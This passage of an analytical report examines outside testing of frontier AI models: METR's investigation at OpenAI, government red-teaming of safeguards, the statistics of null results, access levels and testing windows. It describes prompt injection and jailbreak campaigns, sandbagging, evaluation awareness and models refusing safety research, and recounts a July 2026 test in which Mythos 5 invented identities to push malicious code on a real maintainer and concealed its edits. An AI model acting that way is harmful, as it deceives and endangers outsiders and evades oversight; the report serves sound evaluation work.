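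These explanations are reasonable for a study of the attack itself, but they don't help establish whether OpenAI should have prevented it. The warnings in May matter most to that question. The public learned about them from OpenAI's own account, which the investigators hadn't seen before publication and didn't check. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when the company had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. Outside researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew about one such case, a hijacked German website, by June, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026).

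METR's independence was also imperfect. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which it probably needed to handle so much data. More important, the investigators acknowledged that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some judgement calls in the editing. They stood by their conclusions, but unlike FDA inspectors, they need a company's invitation to return.

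METR had called for broader powers in such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms with OpenAI. The powers included automated searches of the training data for similar incidents and experiments that remove part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

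Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company spoke of a pattern of misconduct but gave no details in public, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

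Korbak disagrees. He said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still working out its rules for outside investigators at the time and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang's case was about access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

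Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and Korbak's explanation rests on a conversation that nobody else has described publicly. The three cases may also have different explanations. But employees who don't know exactly why OpenAI dismissed a colleague may well tell an outside tester less, even if the company had good grounds. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

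The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it hasn't. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed with METR and three other organizations to place assessors inside the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. Transluce, another research group, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

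OpenAI's programme gives outsiders access to training records and internal use, which a pre-release test rarely includes. This is still less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

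The terms also restrict how assessors can use interviews, according to Apollo's summary, which is quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under these rules, Apollo could probably have reported a Ranbaxy-style fraud if an insider had pointed it to the right files, but not on the insider's word alone.

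The law gives employees more protection for talking to a government tester than to a private one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A federal authority presumably includes CAISI, but METR, a private organization, isn't on the list. The protection covers only serious dangers and violations of the act. An employee who merely thinks a test was badly designed, or a colleague left out an awkward result, would have to rely on the developer's own rules.

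## New tests run by government teams

Government AI testers spend much of their time running their own tests on products that developers have already tested, which drug regulators seldom do. A new test can reveal a problem that the developer never looked for and so never recorded.

Government teams test what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it misbehaves without being asked to. These tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. For example, if experts can't break a safeguard in a week, someone else may still be able to.

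The American and British institutes ran their first joint pre-release tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They found the two models mostly about as capable as comparable ones, although o1 solved some cryptography problems that the others couldn't. Publicly known tricks usually got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards, a weakness it shared with its competitors. The tests led to no publicly known change in either release.

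### Measuring what a model can do

AISI's biology tests show how much work a good capability test takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a set of more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts, most with PhDs, scored only 38%, so the test can also measure models that are better than experts. Models first beat the experts in 2024 and later exceeded their score by up to 60%, which works out to a score of about 61%.

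A model that can answer questions can't necessarily help in a laboratory, so AISI also asks models to write complete protocols for experiments. An AI grader marks each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means an essential step is missing. AISI then checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. In another study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with the help of advanced models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have.

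A developer could run such studies too, but AISI can use the same expert scores and laboratory checks for every company's models. The results matter for a release only if they differ from what the developer has already assumed. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. OpenAI had already switched on the matching safeguards, so a government test that confirmed the danger would have changed little.

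OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level of the company's scale, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An outside capability test is most useful when a developer has rated its model just below a threshold, but the public rarely learns whether a government tester disagreed with such a rating. A result that matches the developer's rating can still help the government prepare, for instance by prompting it to warn the people who defend its networks.

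### Attacks on safeguards

The best-documented discoveries by government testers are ways around safeguards. One involved ChatGPT Agent, which can act on websites where its user has logged in. This makes it a target for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and hopes that the agent will follow them. OpenAI and several outside cybersecurity organizations tested for this before the release. In OpenAI's tests, the model ignored 95% to 99.5% of irrelevant instructions but resisted only 67% to 78% of attempts to steal data through the visual browser. These figures are for the model without its surrounding filters and user confirmations, so OpenAI knew it needed those protections.

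CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system was built. It later attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first CAISI thought they were useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a hijacking of the agent itself, in an attack that worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

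This is strong evidence that a government team can find something that a developer and its contractors have missed. CAISI's team knew both ordinary software security and AI, while the earlier testers had concentrated on prompt injections that steal data. The case is weaker evidence for pre-release testing, because CAISI's successful work was on a product that people were already using. The harm avoided also depends on how soon an attacker, or OpenAI's own staff, would have found the same combination, and nobody can observe that.

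AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to a pre-release test. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and continued through the release of both products in July and August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some of their refusals removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many different forbidden requests. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

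AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Others led OpenAI to correct how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers, the AI filters that detect dangerous content. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger. Universal attacks were still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

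OpenAI also put more than 5,000 hours into three other safeguard-testing campaigns, so AISI wasn't making up for a lack of effort by the company. OpenAI already knew that its safeguards were imperfect. In a deliberately difficult test described in the system card, its main biology monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content. AISI identified specific ways around the safeguards, which helps more with fixing them than knowing only that such ways exist. The two efforts can't be compared by discoveries per hour, because OpenAI's account doesn't include AISI's hours and the reported flaws may differ in severity. AISI also had advantages that a criminal would lack. For example, OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, which made their work faster but means that some of the flaws would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

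CAISI and AISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to spot and prevent jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one universal jailbreak that exposed a class of weaknesses. Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of just blocking that attack. This is probably the most substantial change that a developer has publicly credited to government testers. Anthropic patched or improved its filters after other discoveries.

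The testers made some of these discoveries before release and some afterwards. Anthropic didn't say which institute made each discovery or when, so it is unclear whether the restructuring came in time for the models the testers were examining. Anthropic thought the testers' access had made a large difference. It had given them live classifier scores, details of how the safeguards worked and a list of known weaknesses.

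By the time of its trends report, AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. The effort an attack takes is therefore a more useful measure of a particular model than whether the attack succeeds. AISI's experts compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much effort to break as the other. They later needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and AISI couldn't verify the fix.

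Developers have since automated much of this work. OpenAI attacks its models with GPT-Red, an AI system that invents jailbreaks and prompt injections. In one of these tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%, so about one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. But OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train Astra, and a model may do better against an attacker used in its training. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore generated half of the prompts with an attacker that had played no part in training. It also brought in Gray Swan, a company that specializes in such attacks. A government team can also help by using methods that are new to the model, as long as it doesn't mostly repeat attacks the developer already knows.

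### Tests of unsupervised behaviour

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that behaviour is harder to test than capability because the tester has to find out what a model will do, not only what it can do. AISI applied its methods to three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but the early version of Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research. A refusal is much less worrying than secret sabotage because the user can see it, but a company that wants help with safety research would still want to know about it. In its trends report, AISI similarly had no evidence that models underperformed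 on purpose on their own, though they could sometimes do so when a tester told them to.

Null results are worth having, but they reassure less than they seem to. When a model does nothing wrong in a series of independent runs, a common rule of thumb gives the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still plausible:

*highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs*

After 300 test runs without misbehavior, the true rate of misbehavior could still be 1%. If users gave the model a million similar tasks, it could misbehave in 10,000 of them. This estimate assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model can't tell the two apart.

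A developer can run far more tests than a small institute. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which got about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside tester therefore has to contribute scenarios that the developer didn't think of. But these are a poor check on the developer's tests if the model can tell that it is being tested in both. OpenAI listed this evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results for Astra, and AISI left Astra out of part of a later study because the model recognized the simulation too often.

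### What the tests found and changed

| Test | Before release? | Had the developer missed the problem? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Yes | Mostly no new problem | Nothing publicly known |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | No, despite early access | Yes | OpenAI fixed it within one business day |
| AISI on OpenAI's biology safeguards, 2025 | Partly | Yes, for particular attacks | OpenAI changed settings, enforcement and classifiers |
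| CAISI and AISI on Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Partly | Apparently | Anthropic restructured one safeguard and patched others |
| AISI on sabotage of safety research | For at least one of four models | No sabotage found | Nothing publicly known |

The accounts of the 2025 safeguard tests come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published on 12 September 2025 and chose their own examples. Publishing a flaw that has already been fixed makes the company look open and the government testers look useful. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and would embarrass the company if it had decided not to fix it. Few companies would write a post about a test that found nothing. The published cases therefore show that government testers can find serious flaws, but not how often they do. The null results come from AISI's own publications, which is a good reason to let testers publish their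 own findings.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department. This suggests the examples from 2025 weren't isolated. But the count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers already knew about, and the department has some interest in making its institute look productive.

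### The July 2026 incident at AISI

The most alarming behaviour AISI has reported occurred during a capability test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test as a comparison between a new simulated computer network and an older one. In 122 runs, agents running on seven models tried to break into the networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations. Seventeen of these actions occurred in nine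 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other two in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

In the worst case, the agent researched the software project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent in the same test also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

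Because of this contact between agents, the runs weren't independent, so nine out of 43 (21%) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem and found no real-world harm from it. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. OpenAI learned of its model's part in it on 3 August, the day before AISI made the incident public.

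AISI accepted part of the blame. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't tell the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. That mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

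Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", and AISI couldn't tell at first whether the model believed they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

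With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. By a rough calculation, that result is consistent with a true rate between 3% and 31%.

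Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Five of the six other models in this part of the study, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

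Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, which means looking for reasons to think its plan was acceptable. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although people who use such tools have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is reasonable evidence for motivated reasoning, since ordinary confusion should sometimes have led to the opposite conclusion. However, everything in the follow-up experiments really was simulated, so a model that attacked because it had noticed this would have been right. The researchers recommend taking such behaviour seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 also wrote that the targets were simulated when they were real.

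Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training and greater awareness of being tested are possible explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues think that awareness may explain part of the improvement in Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their first set of experiments. AISI has some interest in blaming the model more than its own test, and Anthropic has the opposite interest. It therefore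 helps that AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

AISI described the behaviour as precisely what it exists to uncover. That is generous, because the test was meant to compare two simulated networks and a human reviewer had to stop the malicious code. Still, AISI learned something important about a model already in use. Mythos 5 was available by invitation for defensive security work, without the filters built into Anthropic's public model Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI stressed that its test conditions didn't reflect how the models reach the public, but for Mythos 5 the difference may have been fairly small.

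The incident also delayed AISI's work. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and, by early August, had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking, on 3 September, so the pause came at a bad time for checking it. The pause didn't cover all of AISI's work, however, and AISI may still have tested Astra in other ways.

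Private testers have made similar mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, told the models they had no internet access when they did, and one broke into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target. OpenAI has promised to review its arrangements with all outside testers for internet access, reduced safeguards and monitoring. Giving a capable model a hacking task with its safeguards off and a way onto the internet is dangerous whoever runs the test. Each additional tester therefore adds another opportunity for such mistakes, which is a drawback of independent testing.

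Anthropic had similar trouble with a testing partner whose supposedly isolated tests were connected to the internet. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them in August while gathering files to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review uncovered an incident before the review began.

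## What a short test with limited access can detect

If a government team tests a model for a week and finds nothing wrong, the strength of that evidence depends partly on how many times the team tried to find a problem and partly on what the developer let it see. The number of attempts is easier to quantify.

### What a clean result rules out

If a failure has probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, solve

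*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so *p* ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of thumb that applied to tests of unsupervised behaviour. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Test with no failures | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million similar uses |
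|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized drug trial | 1,000 patients | 1 in 333 | up to 3,000 |
| Large drug trial | 3,000 patients | 1 in 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| Test of an AI model | 500 tasks | 0.6% | up to 6,000 |

The first row assumes a larger trial than most drugs get. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues, as reported by MDedge. Even among 3,000 patients, a side effect that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once. Doctors might also attribute a single case to something else.

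More trials help, but with diminishing returns. If a developer had already run 54,000 tasks without a failure, its upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 18,000. Another 500 runs of the same kind by an outside tester, also without a failure, would lower that bound by less than 1%.

The bound also depends on assumptions that AI tests often break, such as that the runs are independent. Suppose the 500 runs are really 50 tasks with ten attempts each, and a model that fails a task once fails it on nearly every attempt. The test then has only about 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is 6% instead of 0.6%.

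Another assumption is that the test resembles real use. Suppose the test covers the kinds of task that make up 90% of use, and the model fails on 5% of the rest. It will fail 5,000 times in a million uses, and more runs on the covered tasks would not reveal those failures. AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that its automated tests don't mirror real-world use, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Drug trials have a similar problem when they exclude the patients most at risk, as the antidepressant trials excluded people who were acutely suicidal.

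The rule is least useful when someone is looking for a weakness. If one wording in 100,000 gets a model to give dangerous instructions, a tester who tries 500 random wordings has a 0.5% chance of finding one that works. An attacker can use software to try far more wordings and share one that works, and anyone who copies it will succeed nearly every time. The failure rate over random wordings is still 1 in 100,000, but it is now a poor measure of the danger.

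### Estimating how many flaws remain

When two teams each find flaws, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose the developer's team finds 20 flaws, a government team finds 12, and eight are on both lists. The government team found eight of the developer's 20, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws there are, then its 12 flaws are 40% of the total, and the total is 30. In general:

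*total flaws ≈ a × b ÷ m*

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of flaws each team found, and *m* is the number both teams found. Together the teams found 20 + 12 − 8 = 24 different flaws, so about six remain.

Chance alone makes this imprecise. If there were really 40 flaws, the teams would still have at least eight in common about 15% of the time.

A bigger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. The following system has 76 flaws, but would produce almost the same lists:

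| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Found by the developer | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Found by the government team | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Expected on both lists | 7.9 | 0.3 | 8.2 |

The formula would again give an estimate of about six remaining flaws, when there are actually about 52, nearly all of them hard to find. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. The error is largest when the teams think alike, because both then miss the same problems for the same reason.

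The estimate can also be too high. If the developer tests for biological misuse and the government team tests for hacking, they may find no flaws in common, however thorough they are. Sharing information has a similar effect. Anthropic gave government testers a list of known weaknesses, which saved them from finding the same ones again but also removed most of the overlap that the estimate depends on. A developer could get both benefits by holding back its list for the first few days of a test, counting the overlap and then sharing everything.

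Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the published cases. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, but not how many of the reported flaws OpenAI's own testing had also found.

### What each level of access reveals

A tester with more access can answer different questions, not just answer the same ones faster.

| What the tester gets | Questions it opens | What stays hidden |
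|---|---|---|
| The public product | Can someone cause harm with what customers can use? | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
| A version without safeguards | How capable is the model when it always tries to help? | How hard the safeguards are to beat |
| Documentation and live safeguard scores | Where are the defences weak? Is an attack getting closer to working? | Why the model behaves as it does |
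| The model's reasoning text | Is the model cheating, holding back or aware of the test? | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| The weights, or the ability to train the model | Can more training bring out hidden abilities or undo a protection? | Most of what happened in the original training |

A tester who can examine a product's separate parts still needs to test the whole product. AISI tested OpenAI's product both end to end and in separate parts, and OpenAI considered this "especially beneficial" because some of the flaws were in how the parts fitted together.

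Access to a version of the model without safeguards helps testers develop attacks as well as measure capabilities. Anthropic supplied models at several levels of protection, so testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The unprotected version also showed them what a harmful answer looked like. Without that comparison, a tester who gets past a filter may not know whether the model's answer is dangerous or useless.

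Seeing a safeguard's scores helps testers refine their attacks. When a filter blocks an attack, a tester using the public product learns only that it failed. If the tester can also see that changing a sentence lowered the filter's score from 0.98 to 0.71, they know to build on that change.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text helps evaluators tell whether a model with a low score was unable to do the task or was holding back. METR had AI software review GPT-5's reasoning during a pre-release test in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. However, this evidence depends on the company answering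 the checklist accurately and the model writing down what it is doing.

Even with this access, METR assessed only some of the risks. It didn't assess GPT-5's alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches what its developer intended) or its potential for misuse, such as helping with biological weapons. Even a detailed outside test can leave most of a developer's safety case unexamined.

The last row of the table matters most for protections that more training could remove. In October 2026 AISI published a study of biological AI models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects didn't necessarily survive further training. A tester who could only send questions to the models would have seen that the filtering worked but missed this weakness.

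Government testers have their deepest technical access to open models, even though they may have no agreement with the companies that developed them. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it or examine its internal activity, while a tester needs the developer's permission to do either with a closed American model. But downloading a model doesn't provide the developer's documentation or test records.

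### Whether deeper access finds more

Anthropic and OpenAI both think that deeper and longer access helped the government testers. Anthropic found that more access let the testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities, and that continuing collaboration uncovered more complex ones than single evaluations could. The teams were in contact every day at critical times. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". It met with AISI about once a week.

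This is plausible, and the companies were well placed to judge, but nobody ran a controlled comparison by giving an equally skilled team the public product for the same number of weeks. The testers who had the most access also had the most time and the most help from the developer's engineers, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Carlisle's study of raw trial data had a similar weakness, because the journal was more likely to get the data when its editors were already suspicious.

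A better comparison of access levels would not be expensive. A government team could spend three days testing the public version of a product and record what it found. The developer would then grant the next level of access, and the team would test for three more days and record what else it found. Some later discoveries would come from practice rather than the new access, so a second team should start with full access. Even a few such tests would help developers and governments decide which kinds of access are worth the security risk.

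### How long testers get

Developers and testers often don't disclose how long a pre-release test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists cases in which they did. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table shows the main cases from late 2024 onwards.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
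|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
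| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organization | 8 days |

The two figures for o3, one from OpenAI and one from METR, may describe the same period if OpenAI was counting working days. During the one-week window for Opus 4.5, CAISI attacked the model on at least two or three days.

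These cases may not be typical. All the government testing windows in the table are for Anthropic's models, perhaps only because Anthropic published the dates. AISI worked on OpenAI's biology safeguards for about three months in 2025, much longer than any test in the table. Some developers also start outside testing early. People outside OpenAI began attacking versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, though it isn't clear how long any one of them had access.

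In 2026, Anthropic declined to let the government tester AISI evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), an account of Financial Times reporting.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, suggests a longer period. Its appendix on evaluations, as quoted by miclchen, describes 20 business days or more as "appropriate" for most of the serious risks and test methods that the code covers. This reads more like guidance than a strict minimum, since "most" allows exceptions. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, similarly describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

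None of the tests in the table lasted that long. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received access exactly 20 business days before the release, but tested for only three of those four weeks. The 30 days that the American executive order allows would be enough if a developer gave the government all of them.

AISI's own plans show what testers give up when they have less time. In 2024 it described three tiers of testing:

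- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks once AISI has checked the results and written them up.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff work on getting better results from the particular model, develop new attacks and look closely at examples.
- Elevated tests take several weeks. They include full attacks by experts, and sometimes studies of how much a model helps real people with a task.

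AISI described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards. By that standard, three working days with Opus 4.6 were enough for the light tests but not for the usual checking and reporting. A light test could still reveal a big jump in ability, but it would be much less likely to reveal a flaw that nobody had written a test for.

A team can get more from a short testing window by writing tasks, testing them on older models and recruiting experts before the new model arrives. But it can't prepare for behaviour it discovers only after testing starts. Apollo Research got its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was probably more useful to readers than reporting a clean result from unsuitable tests.

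METR now does less of this kind of work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluations published in partnership with developers in 2025, but only two in the first eleven months of 2026. METR has put more effort into reviewing companies' risk reports and examining how they use AI internally, work that doesn't have to fit between the end of training and a launch.

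Some important results come after a model's launch. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked outside software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI may have known this before it published, but if it didn't know by the release, a longer testing window might have given OpenAI the result before then.

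### How computing budgets change the result

A test can also be too short to show what a model can do. Testers usually stop the model after a set number of tokens to limit the cost. If it was still making progress at that point, its score underestimates its ability.

In early 2026, AISI and Irregular, a private testing company, tested the effect of raising the token limits on a selection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that summarized earlier work whenever the model's context window filled up. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

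The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds roughly 5.4 points. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would measure about 18%. If the developer's danger threshold were 25%, the tester would place the model below it, but an attacker who used 50 million tokens would get a model above it.

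Later results in AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) show how large the effect can be. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the previous year look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

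More computing doesn't help on every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the computing budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones, using six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks that don't involve hacking.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
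|---|---|---|---|
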